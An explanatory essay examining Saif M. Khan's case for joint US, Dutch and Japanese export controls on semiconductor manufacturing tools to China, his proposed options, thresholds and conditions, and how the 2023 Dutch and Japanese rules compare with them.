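# Saif M. Khan's case for joint US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

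## Chipmaking tools and what Khan proposed

Between 2019 and 2021 Saif M. Khan, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should jointly stop selling China the machines that make advanced computer chips. Companies in those three countries supply nearly all such machines. Without these machines, he reasoned, Chinese factories could not make advanced chips, and China would have to keep importing them from the United States and its allies, which could then refuse to sell them to the Chinese military. The argument depends on joint action because no one country makes every machine that an advanced factory needs. If one country restricts its firms alone, foreign competitors may take their sales.

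### How a fab makes a chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a disc of silicon called a wafer and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For a typical layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film. A resist processing tool, also called a track, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and the track then develops the resist, washing part of it away. An etching tool removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Between steps, inspection tools look for defects and metrology tools measure the features, because a fault in one layer can ruin the layers above it. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

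Engineers group chip manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, named in nanometres (nm). *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) says that each new node fits about twice as many transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into the same area. The number is now more a label than a measurement. Intel's 22 nm node, for example, matched what other chipmakers sold as 16 or 14 nm. When the paper was written, the most advanced fabs worked at 5 nm, while China's top chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), made small volumes at 14 nm.

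The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the most advanced kind. Immersion scanners, the next most advanced, project argon fluoride (ArF) laser light through water. ASML dominates that market too, and its only rival is Nikon of Japan. Khan (2019) explained in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that fabs use immersion scanners for nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, is the main supplier of tracks and sells deposition and etching tools. The large American firms are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both strong in deposition and etching, and KLA, which specialises in inspection and metrology.

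### Export licences and goods made abroad

Governments publish lists of goods that companies can export only if officials grant a licence. Many of these lists follow one agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states, including Russia. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, found that US officials reviewed applications to export listed goods to China case by case and approved most of them. In 2018 companies filed only seven applications for chipmaking tools, and officials approved them all. The number was low partly because the list by then covered few of the tools that US firms sold.

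Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an export unless the exporter shows a reason to approve it. The policy's effect depends on which goods it covers. When the United States restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, it applied the presumption only to tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Khan pointed out that nearly all tools used for those chips are also used for 14 nm production, so almost everything fell under the more lenient case-by-case review.

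Technical definitions can leave gaps just as wide. The US list covered scanners able to print features of 45 nm or less, and it defined that ability with a formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The best immersion scanners use a wavelength of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a calculated resolution of 50 nm. Khan calculated that every immersion scanner therefore fell outside the list, even though fabs were using such machines to make 7 nm chips.

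US law can also cover goods made in other countries. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under US controls if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of it. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreign factories produce with certain US technology. In 2020 Washington wrote a version of this rule for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, requiring a licence for chips made for Huawei with US equipment at any fab in the world. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, complied. Washington added three more such rules in 2022, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Khan accepted that this power works, but he wanted to keep it for grave cases in which cooperation had failed, because such rules are hard to enforce and they impose on allies.

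### From a possibility to a recommendation

Khan studied physics and law and practised intellectual property law for a decade, according to *Saif Khan*, his CSET biography. He was later a director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, as confirmed by ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory where he was a visiting professor. *Saif Khan*, his biography at the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where he is now a fellow, also lists work as counselor to the Secretary of Commerce and senior adviser to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. These posts do not by themselves show that he wrote any of the later rules.

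In December 2019 Khan described joint US, Dutch and Japanese controls as a possibility. He wrote that restricting lithography tools could keep China dependent on imported chips for artificial intelligence, and that cutting off advanced tools would eventually limit Chinese fabs to the 90 nm node at best. In the same passage he said that toolmakers would lose revenue at least for a while, that some might move to countries without controls, and that China could retaliate. He mentioned presumptive denial of export licenses only in an endnote, as something a new regime "could" include, next to a fallback in case the Dutch stayed out.

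Four months later, Khan recommended the policy outright. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), he and his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn wrote that the allies "can and should" restrict chipmaking tools, beginning with lithography for 45 nm and below, and should stop routinely granting licences. They welcomed a recent Dutch decision not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV equipment to China, and they asked governments to close the immersion loophole. They also wanted to stop foreign engineers from servicing the tools China had already bought. They expected that without repairs these tools would wear out and fabs at 45 nm and below would face closure.

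On 29 July 2020 both men spoke to a Commerce Department advisory committee. Khan told it that acting without "full buy-in from all partners" would be "worse than doing nothing at all", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls*. He also warned of near-term revenue losses that exporters could not avoid. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, an undated summary, gives the reasoning behind the first remark: if only the US stops selling, China buys elsewhere, and US industry suffers while China's access hardly changes.

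The full set of options appeared in January 2021. That March, in *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Khan (2021) said that no single country controls all the inputs. He urged senators to tighten multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and pay for joint research with allies.

### The three tool options of 2021

Khan's first aim in the January brief was to slow the building of Chinese fabs. He proposed restricting Chinese firms' access to chip design software and designs as a backup if controls on tools and materials failed or proved politically impossible. He offered three packages of controls on the tools.

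Option 1A covers lithography only. The Netherlands would keep blocking EUV scanners, the Netherlands and Japan would restrict immersion scanners, and Japan could also restrict the tracks used with both. The United States and Germany would control EUV components their firms make, such as light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, to make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own scanners. Governments would also keep their controls on slower techniques such as electron-beam lithography, because a military buyer may need only a small number of chips.

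1A is attractive because it is simple. Washington has to persuade only two governments, and a fab that cannot get scanners for a production line has no reason to buy the line's other tools. Khan also called lithography highly specific to particular nodes, which is truer of EUV than of immersion. Immersion scanners are used for everything from 45 nm to 7 nm, so a ban on them affects that whole range. The obvious weakness of 1A was political, because the Dutch might not agree to refuse licences.

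In that case, under Option 1B, the United States and Japan would lead controls on other tools that China could get only from them and a few partners. Khan proposed controlling atomic layer etching tools, which remove material almost one layer of atoms at a time; advanced ion implanters, which fire atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour; and inspection and metrology tools. Britain would have to join the controls on etching tools, and Taiwan those on ion implanters. He thought Japan was more inclined than the Netherlands to work with Washington on export controls, which made a US-Japanese core easier to assemble.

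But 1B is weaker. China's best prospects for making its own tools lay outside lithography, so these controls might not last as long. Many of the tools also work at several nodes, so officials have to base licensing decisions on the destination, refusing a licence for a 16 nm fab and granting one for an older line. Khan rated the risk of diversion as low because the machines are room-sized and fragile, and usually need the maker's staff to install them. He knew of no case of a Chinese buyer diverting one. As a safeguard, exporting countries could insist on inspections, or refuse every licence to a company that owned an advanced fab until it sold that fab.

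Under option 1C, the allies would restrict everything in 1A and 1B. This package is the most complicated and needs the most governments, but Khan gave two reasons for it. One was insurance in case controls on lithography alone failed. If China had only lithography tools to replace, it could spend billions of dollars a year on developing them. The Chinese firm Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was already planning an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, though Khan expected it to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading commercial machines. Replacing every kind of tool at once would be far more daunting, and China might give up and import chips instead.

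His other reason was that by restricting its own tools as well, the United States would put "skin in the game" and encourage the Dutch and the Japanese to be strict. Under 1A, those two allies give up sales of scanners, which American firms do not make. In an endnote, however, Khan observed that a Chinese fab without scanners would have no use for the American tools that work with them, so US firms would lose those sales under 1A too. On that reading, part of what Washington offers under 1C is a loss its companies would suffer anyway. The offer may still matter to a Dutch minister who has to defend the policy at home.

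### Where to draw the line

Each option also needs a node threshold, below which the allies refuse to supply Chinese fabs. Khan compared four.

| Threshold | Tools that mark it | Chinese capacity, 2021 | Khan's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Mostly immersion scanners | Significant | The boldest choice, but only moderately effective, as China already had many such lines |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion scanners; tools for new transistor materials | Small | Highly effective at least in the near term; China was trying to make its own 28 nm tools |
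| 16 nm and below | Tools for three-dimensional transistors | Minimal | Highly effective in the medium or long term, at little cost to toolmakers |
| 5 nm and below | EUV scanners | None | Very hard for China to overcome, but perhaps too narrow to limit its capacity much |

A higher threshold would deny China more tools, but toolmakers would lose more sales, and the controls would cover older machines that Chinese firms are closer to copying. In 2020 Khan and Flynn favored a 45 nm threshold. By January 2021 Khan thought 28 or 16 nm would be "more sustainably effective" and kept 5 nm as a fallback, in case China made good progress on other tools but not on EUV. He also suggested that the United States could offer to limit controls to a few core technologies at 16 nm and below if China ended its chip subsidies.

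### Khan's conditions for success

Khan attached conditions to all of this, most of them in the January 2021 brief.

1. Every country that makes a controlled tool takes part, and the allies control only what China cannot make for itself. Otherwise, he wrote, governments should not apply the controls at all.
2. Officials presumptively deny licences when the buyer is a Chinese fab, and Congress checks that they do. Fabs in China that belong to US or allied companies could be exempt under conditions, but new ones should not be.
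3. The controls extend to technical data, repair services and key components. Khan thought a repair cut-off might even shrink China's existing advanced capacity, though he called this more speculative. In a March 2021 report with Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson, summarised on a page at CSET, he added light sources for immersion scanners to the components that allies should control.
4. A new forum aligns control lists, licensing policies and lists of restricted companies. He proposed the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan as members, because agreement through Wassenaar could be slow and difficult.
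5. Governments compensate the affected firms with research funding equal to the gross margin they lose, meaning revenue minus the direct cost of the goods. Khan expected the losses to last about two years, and he saw the money partly as a way to win allies over.

Khan wanted the allies to refuse the chips themselves to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military, but to keep selling them widely for peaceful commercial use. He argued that broad chip controls could do severe and lasting damage to US chipmakers and would needlessly harm China's wider economy. Khan and Flynn had also argued in 2020 that China has less reason to build up its own fabs if it can buy foreign chips. They advised against tightening chip controls until the tool controls had taken effect.

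## The market figures and past cases behind Khan's argument

Khan supported the proposal with market shares, past cases of export control, and projections of what the controls would cost and achieve. The market shares are the most reliable evidence, but they show who sold chipmaking tools at the time, and the argument depends on who could sell them if those suppliers stopped.

### Who sells the tools

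Khan wrote in December 2019 that firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking tools, and that six of them held 78 percent. He took the 90 percent figure from a 2016 US Commerce Department report. Newer data in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) were similar, with American firms making 44 percent of fab tool sales in 2019, Japanese firms 29 percent, European firms 23 percent and Chinese firms 1 percent.

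| Firm | Country | Share of world tool sales | Share of the firm's revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 18.8% | 30% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17.6% | 15% |
| Lam Research | United States | 16.8% | 16% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 16.7% | 18% |
| KLA | United States | 6.4% | 16% |
| Nikon | Japan | about 2% | 28% |

The last column covers each company's whole business, including products such as Nikon's cameras, so it is only a rough guide to what tool controls would cost. Still, the burden would fall unevenly, because Applied Materials earned 30 percent of its revenue in China, twice the proportion at ASML.

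In January 2021, Khan listed the smallest group of countries that could cut off the supply of each type of chipmaking tool. This is more useful than knowing that countries have a combined market share of 90 percent, because a fab needs every type of tool and cannot use an etching tool in place of a scanner. A country can stop a production line if it is the only source of one indispensable tool, but may not be able to if it has half the market in five tools.

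| Tool | Smallest group of countries |
|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Netherlands |
| Immersion scanners | Netherlands, Japan |
| Tracks for EUV and immersion scanners | Japan |
| Atomic layer etching tools | United States, Japan, Britain |
| Advanced chemical vapour deposition tools, which form films from a gas | United States, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea |
| Advanced ion implanters | United States, Japan, Taiwan |
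| Rapid thermal processing tools, which heat the wafer briefly | United States, Japan, South Korea |
| Planarization tools, which polish a finished layer flat | United States, Japan, South Korea |
| Wafer metrology and inspection tools | United States, Japan; for some types also the Netherlands, Germany, Israel, South Korea or France |

No row lists the United States alone, and only the first omits Japan. On these figures, the Dutch alone could block EUV scanners, and the Japanese alone could block the most advanced tracks. Khan correctly told the Senate that no single country controls all the inputs, but a country needs to control only one to block a fab. Of the three countries, only the United States could not do this alone, because it had no such tool to withhold.

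Even where American firms hold most of a market, Chinese fabs may be able to buy the same kind of tool from other suppliers. American firms dominate the market for ion implanters, but the Japanese firm SMIT sells all three main types. If the American firms Applied Materials and Axcelis stop supplying a Chinese fab, it can order from SMIT, so the American share falls and the fab loses little. The market for planarization tools is similar. Later figures from CSET imply that American firms held about 67 percent of it in 2019, but Ebara of Japan, KCTech of South Korea and Hwatsing of China also sold these tools.

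Market shares also don't show how good a rival's tool is. Hitachi of Japan sells inspection tools, but Khan thought replacing American metrology and inspection equipment would be hard for the next decade. Washington might be able to act alone in that field for years before rival tools were good enough to replace American ones.

Market share is also a poor guide to China's abilities. Chinese firms had 2.9 percent of the market for one major class of etching tools in 2019, but TSMC was using machines from one of them, AMEC, in its 7 and 5 nm lines, according to Khan and colleagues. They add that Washington removed dry etching tools from its control list in 2016 because it recognised that Chinese firms had become competitive.

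### When buyers found substitutes

Khan's main precedent for the failure of one-country controls is the satellite trade. He writes that after the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, foreign makers began serving the customers that American firms had to turn away. Some offered products with no American parts, so that US arms-export rules would not apply. He also says the controls led companies to move operations abroad. He relies on a 2014 Commerce Department assessment, but does not give a figure for the lost sales or say how long the change took. The precedent fits ion implanters, which several countries already make, much better than EUV scanners, which only one country makes.

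In 2015 Washington barred several of China's National Supercomputing Centers from buying Intel processors. Khan writes that the ban "backfired". Chinese engineers used a domestic design, the Sunway SW26010, and their TaihuLight machine was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. Khan thought the chips might also have been made in China. If so, help from allies would have changed little. He cites the case to support a separate condition, that controls should cover only what China cannot make. The case has limited relevance to the commercial market, though, because a state laboratory can accept a processor that few companies would buy. Khan and colleagues found that China's large businesses still imported 95 percent of their central processors.

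In May 2019 the US put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to sell to. Huawei had been stockpiling components for a year. After the listing, some chip companies, including American ones, continued to supply it from factories abroad, and it began replacing American parts with foreign ones. Khan cites a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) figure for leading US chip firms, which saw median revenue declines of 4 to 9 percent. Their growth had already slowed sharply by late 2018, after the first US tariffs on China, so the listing may not explain the whole decline.

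The same listing worked at once for chip design software, where American firms held 96 percent of the market. Huawei could replace American products only where rivals sold substitutes, so it could no longer develop the most advanced designs once the American supplier Synopsys stopped its updates. A representative of Empyrean, China's leading design-software company, said that helping Huawei would be like a car dealer supplying airplanes or rockets.

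Only one of these older cases, the Soviet Union's purchases of Western equipment, concerns chipmaking tools. According to Khan, the CIA estimated in 1986 that Moscow had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s on more than 3,000 pieces of equipment, enough for 24 fabs. The equipment met up to a third of Soviet production needs. The agency thought that without Western chip technology, the Soviet lag of eight to nine years would have grown by another decade, and output would have been 75 percent lower for small and medium chips and at least 90 percent lower for large ones.

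Khan concludes that the controls could have succeeded with stricter enforcement. The equipment count supports his view of how much the tools mattered. The extra decade is weaker evidence, because it is an estimate of what would have happened under different conditions. The Soviet case is also in tension with his low estimate of the risk of diversion, since Soviet buyers obtained thousands of machines that Western governments had meant to withhold, though modern scanners are probably harder to divert.

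Two further cases in Khan's notes suggest that when a dominant supplier restricts exports alone, its buyers are vulnerable at first but then invest in alternatives. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials, which put Samsung's fabs at risk. South Korean firms began developing replacements and finding other suppliers, and in December Japan withdrew the controls on photoresists. In 2010 China restricted sales of rare earths to Japan. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and China's share of world mine output fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018.

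### When American action was enough

In 2018 the US government put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, on the Entity List for allegedly stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its tools. Khan writes that staff from Applied Materials "packed up and left" on the day of the announcement. Engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. The plant halted operations in 2019.

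Khan suggests that ASML, though Dutch, may have left because it saw little value in supplying scanners to a fab that could not get American deposition, etching and inspection tools. Japanese companies sold some of the same kinds of tools, but executives at several of them, including Tokyo Electron, said anonymously that they would not sell to Chinese firms on the US list. They cited "fairness" and a wish to avoid an American backlash if they took their competitors' business.

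The other case is the 2020 foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Huawei could still buy from TSMC after its 2019 listing, and the new rule stopped this. Khan wrote that this unilateral approach "proved effective", citing TSMC's compliance. He explained that TSMC complied because no advanced fab could run without American tools for the foreseeable future. TSMC had announced plans to stop supplying Huawei only six months before his paper came out, so he could judge whether the supply stopped, but not what Huawei would do next.

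These two cases refute the claim that controls by one country always fail. The United States made both decisions alone, but they worked because Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies went along, whether for commercial reasons, out of caution or because the law required it. Tokyo Electron lost little by refusing one new customer accused of theft, but refusing every advanced fab in China would risk part of the 18 percent of revenue it earned there, and shareholders or Japanese officials might object. This supports a narrower claim, that American controls are most likely to fail over time and for tools that capable rivals are free to sell. Khan's cases do not support his stronger warning that acting without full support would be worse than doing nothing.

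It is harder to tell how much of the substitution the controls themselves cause. Two studies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, point to different causes. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad unilateral controls greatly sped up China's efforts to do without American tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites much older ambitions: a 2006 Chinese plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the roadmap for Beijing's Made in China 2025 programme sought domestic EUV production before 2030. Both can be right, since a government that already wants to replace foreign tools may hurry when it loses access to them. But the older plans mean that Chinese fabs would not have kept buying from foreign suppliers indefinitely, even without the controls.

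### What compensation would cost

Khan proposed to pay toolmakers for their losses, and in January 2021 he estimated the bill. He began with the $13.2 billion that fabs in China were expected to spend on equipment that year. American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94 percent of the market, and the industry's gross margin was 45 percent. He assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years:

$13.2 billion × 0.94 × 0.45 × 2 = about $11.2 billion

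Khan used gross margin because a firm that loses a sale also avoids the cost of making the machine. The margin would have covered research, overheads and profit, so replacing it should in theory leave the firm as well off as before.

The two-year figure is the time fabs elsewhere would need to take up the lost demand. A new leading-edge fab takes about three years to build. Khan subtracted three months for orders already waiting, three months for advance notice of the controls, and six months because toolmakers start shipping before the building is finished.

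| Controls apply to | Share of equipment spending in China | Gross margin lost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| All fabs | 100% | $11.2 billion |
| 45 nm and below | 72.7% | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 56.4% | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm and below | 8.2% | $0.92 billion |
| 5 nm and below | 0% | Minimal |

Choosing 28 nm over 16 nm makes the policy almost seven times as expensive. Several large fabs in China fall between those thresholds, including some owned by foreign firms. South Korea's SK Hynix made memory chips there at 18 nm, and Intel had a fab at 20 nm. The calculation overstates the cost in one respect, because it covers all fabs in China, while Khan was willing to exempt existing foreign-owned ones under certain conditions.

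Khan called the amounts illustrative. At 28 nm, they come to about $3.2 billion a year, a third of the $9.4 billion that toolmakers spent each year on fab equipment research. He doubted that firms could add public projects on that scale to their own, and thought they might have to replace some of their own spending with public money. The US government, which spent $1.7 billion on semiconductor-specific research in 2019, would also pay Dutch and Japanese companies under his plan. Congress would be hard to persuade, even if losing the allies' support would cost more.

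### Whether lost demand would move

The two-year limit depends on Khan's argument that the world needs a certain number of chips wherever they are made, and that each unit of fab capacity needs roughly the same tools. If China builds less, he reasoned, other countries will build more, and toolmakers will sell to them instead. He quoted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said after the Dutch decision on EUV that scanners the company could not ship to one country would go to another.

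Wennink's remark is good evidence for EUV scanners, since no Chinese fab had yet received one and TSMC and Samsung wanted them. It is weaker evidence for immersion scanners and older tools, which Chinese fabs were buying in large numbers, and some of that demand existed only because the state paid for it. Khan and Flynn report that in late 2018 China imported more American chipmaking tools than Taiwan did, despite having less fab capacity. Subsidies to SMIC equaled more than 40 percent of its revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3 percent at Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

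Commercial fabs elsewhere would not place all of those orders. Khan acknowledged that toolmakers would lose sales that Chinese subsidies had encouraged, but he left this loss out of his calculation. He also acknowledged that chip prices could rise, perhaps for years, if other fabs were already full. Chinese firms might spend the same money on production lines just above the threshold. Toolmakers would then lose less than he calculated, but fewer fabs would move to allied countries.

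BCG was much more pessimistic in *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership*, a March 2020 study that Khan cites. According to Khan's summary, broad unilateral American controls would send the US chip industry into decline. Citing a submission by Lam Research, he adds that requiring licences can do nearly as much harm, even if officials usually approve them, because customers who fear delays or refusals turn to other suppliers.

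BCG's scenario assumes the United States acts alone, so it supports Khan's insistence on involving allies as much as it challenges his plan. Neither that scenario nor any of his past cases tests his more optimistic claim that toolmakers would recover within about two years if all three governments acted together.

### How far China would fall behind

In 2020 Khan and Flynn projected that controls could cut Chinese firms' share of world fab capacity, measured in wafers, from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. The firms' share of what they called quality-adjusted capacity, measured in transistors per month, would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent. The second drop is much steeper because a wafer made at an advanced node holds far more transistors.

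Khan and Flynn made this estimate by subtracting all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below, assuming that Chinese engineers could not maintain the tools themselves. They did not forecast when that capacity would be lost. Their data also counted each site's entire capacity at the smallest node it supported or planned, which exaggerates how much advanced capacity China had to lose. The figures exclude foreign-owned fabs in China. If those are included and the controls spare them, the country's quality-adjusted share would fall from 6.1 to 3.3 percent.

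The forecast about EUV has firmer support. Khan reported CSET's estimate that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV scanners and might never succeed. An EUV scanner has about 100,000 parts, and ASML buys critical ones from specialists, such as mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from TRUMPF. ASML sold its first EUV tool in 2010, and Khan says the technology became ready for mass production in 2020. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts an even longer pre-commercial period, from 2006 to 2019. CSET's estimate is for commercial scanners, which matters because a working prototype may be years away from processing wafers quickly and with few defects.

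Khan and Flynn gave four reasons to expect China to progress slowly: wasteful central planning, a shortage of experienced engineers, the complexity of the machines, and the lead of the established firms. But China had not yet tried very hard. By 2017, its national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion out of $12.7 billion on tools and materials combined. Khan acknowledged in a 2019 endnote that nobody knew how long China would need to acquire the know-how with a concerted effort. A forecast based on years of modest spending is less reliable once controls give Beijing a reason to spend more.

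CSET's summary of the report by Hunt, Khan and Peterson calls catching up "not impossible" and lists five things that would speed it up: foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, experienced staff, and cooperation with fabs. Export controls can restrict the components, the designs and some of the expertise, but they could either increase or reduce cooperation. Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs willing to test and refine their machines while better foreign machines were available, and a ban gives those fabs a strong reason to help. But Khan also expected that if advanced Chinese fabs stopped growing or closed, domestic toolmakers would lose the customers they needed to learn from.

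## How the Dutch and Japanese rules compare with Khan's proposal

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China on 7 October 2022, before the Netherlands or Japan had agreed to do the same. Khan had told officials two years earlier that acting without full support from partners would be worse than doing nothing. The two allies reached an understanding with the United States in late January 2023 and issued their own rules within months. Those rules cover many of the tools Khan listed, but they don't adopt his policy of presumptively refusing licences for sales to Chinese fabs. The first Dutch rules also did not cover older immersion scanners that can help make advanced chips.

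### Why Washington moved first

The American rules set thresholds at 16 nm for logic chips, 18 nm for short-term memory and 128 layers for long-term memory. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper led by Gregory Allen, officials listed 11 types of tool that only advanced fabs use and required a licence to sell them to anyone in China. They refused licences by default if the buyer was Chinese-owned, and applied the same default to every other American tool bound for a fab that makes chips beyond the thresholds. SMIC's 14 nm plants therefore lost access to ordinary tools as well as advanced ones, while its 28 nm plants could still buy the ordinary ones. Officials reviewed sales to foreign-owned fabs case by case. These rules are close to what Khan proposed for a 16 nm threshold, including the leniency towards foreign owners and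 the controls on components and expertise.

Allen gave two reasons for not waiting. Chinese firms were buying tools as fast as they could in case controls came, and lengthy negotiations would have given them time to buy more. Washington also wanted to show its allies that it was willing to bear the costs it asked them to bear, which is Khan's "skin in the game" argument.

The longer the allies stayed out, the greater the risk that their firms would replace the American tools. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace those tools alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese firms had avoided competing with American firms on some tools because expected sales didn't justify the cost of the research. With the Americans gone from China, that research might have become profitable. The allies reached an understanding within four months.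 People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that it included a commitment not to replace the missing American tools, as well as limits on advanced lithography.

Khan was right that it was risky for the United States to impose controls alone, but his warning was too strong for the first year of the US controls. The United States could hurt Chinese fabs on its own for long enough to bring in the Netherlands and Japan. It had also consulted both countries before it acted, so this was not quite the unilateral action he had warned about.

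### What the Dutch rule caught

The Dutch government published its rule on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export these items outside the European Union:

- immersion scanners that meet two technical tests
- tools for atomic layer deposition of certain metals, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time
- tools that grow silicon or silicon-germanium crystal on a wafer
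- tools that deposit certain insulating films
- EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the pattern in an EUV scanner, and the machines that make them
- software and technical data for all of these

EUV scanners already needed a licence, which the Dutch had withheld from China since 2019.

The first test for scanners closed the loophole that Khan described in October 2020, having assumed in 2019 that the older control covered immersion scanners. The Dutch rule kept the 45 nm limit but changed the factor in the resolution formula from 0.35 to 0.25:

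193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = about 50 nm (not controlled)

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = about 36 nm (controlled)

The factor represents how much detail a fab can get from a given lens and light source, and 0.25 is the physical limit for a single exposure. Any value up to about 0.31 would have brought these machines under control.

The second test created a new gap. A scanner needed a licence only if its overlay error, the distance by which it misaligns one exposure with another, was 1.50 nm or less. Overlay matters in multi-patterning, where a fab prints finer features than its scanner can resolve by splitting one layer into several exposures that have to line up. ASML's NXT:2000i has an overlay error of 1.4 nm, so the rule covered it and later models. The rule did not cover the NXT:1980Di, which has an overlay error of 1.6 nm, or the older NXT:1970i. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to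 Tango*, Chinese firms have used multi-patterning on older immersion machines to make more advanced chips than the machines could otherwise produce.

The United States addressed the gap first, claiming authority in October 2023 over scanners with overlay errors up to 2.4 nm if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Netherlands put ASML's 1970i and 1980i scanners under its own licensing, so ASML had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government. In April 2025 the Dutch also added some measuring and inspection equipment, which Khan had included in Option 1B.

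### Japan's 23 items

Japan's trade ministry published its list on 23 May 2023, and the controls took effect on 23 July.

| Kind of tool | Items | What the list includes |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools for metal layers and for films only a few atoms thick |
| Lithography | 4 | Advanced immersion scanners; tracks for EUV; EUV pellicles and the machines that make them |
| Etching | 3 | Tools for very deep, narrow holes and for removing silicon-germanium without damaging silicon |
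| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that prepare wafer surfaces or remove residue |
| Annealing | 1 | Tools that heat a wafer to remove gaps in its metal |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that check the patterned plates for EUV scanners |

The scanner entry applies to Nikon's immersion machines. The etching and deposition entries cover only the most advanced tools of the kinds Tokyo Electron sells.

The important omission from Japan's 2023 list is the track for immersion scanners. The list covers only EUV tracks, which are of little use to a Chinese fab that cannot buy an EUV scanner. A fab that already had immersion scanners could keep buying tracks for them. Japan therefore used less of its power over tracks than Option 1A proposed.

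Japan's controls on etching and deposition, however, went beyond 1A and covered part of 1B. In 2024 Japan added controls on technology for the newest type of transistor and on scanning electron microscopes for examining chips.

### The rules against Khan's conditions

| Khan's condition | Dutch rule, 2023 | Japanese rule, 2023 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control scanners, tracks and other tools that China cannot make | Newer immersion scanners; three kinds of deposition tool | Advanced immersion scanners; EUV tracks; some etching and deposition tools | Dutch: two older scanners in 2024, some inspection tools in 2025. Japan: electron microscopes in 2024 |
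| Threshold at 28 or 16 nm | No node named; older scanners useful below 16 nm escaped | No node named; a technical limit for each tool | Dutch gap much narrower since 2024 |
| Presume denial for Chinese fabs | Case-by-case review | Individual licences; no published presumption | The Dutch partly revoked an ASML licence in late 2023 |
| Cover technical data and repairs | Data, but no general ban on repairs | Data, but no general ban on repairs | The US MATCH Act would restrict repairs |
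| Cover key components | EUV pellicles; no general control on lasers or mirrors | EUV pellicles | Committee text of the MATCH Act lists light sources, optics and lasers |
| Align lists of restricted companies | No | No | No common list |
| Create a new forum | No | No | A US bill, the STRIDE Act, would start one |
| Include the other producing countries | No | No | Washington extended its own rule to several in December 2024 |
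| Compensate toolmakers for lost margin | No | No | No |

The Dutch and Japanese governments met Khan's condition on technical data and part of his condition on tools. The understanding did little to meet the conditions that require a permanent organisation or public money.

The Dutch and Japanese lists leave a gap because they restrict machines by their technical features, whoever the customer is. The American rules also depend on the customer, so a US company needs a licence to sell even an ordinary etching tool to SMIC's 14 nm line. A Japanese company can sell that line an etching tool that falls below the technical limits without a licence under Japan's list. Khan had said that tools used at several nodes would require decisions based on destination. The commitment not to replace American tools may cover some of these sales, but neither published rule includes it.

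### Why the gaps remained

Part of the explanation is legal. Just Security reports that Russia has vetoed updates to the Wassenaar list since 2022, so the allies could not add the tools there. The Dutch relied on a provision of EU law that lets a member state control extra goods for reasons of public security. CSIS points out that many national export-control powers, in the United States and elsewhere, apply only to efforts against weapons of mass destruction. Such powers are harder to apply to a commercial fab than to a missile factory. CSIS adds that US officials took care to connect their own rules to China's nuclear and missile programmes.

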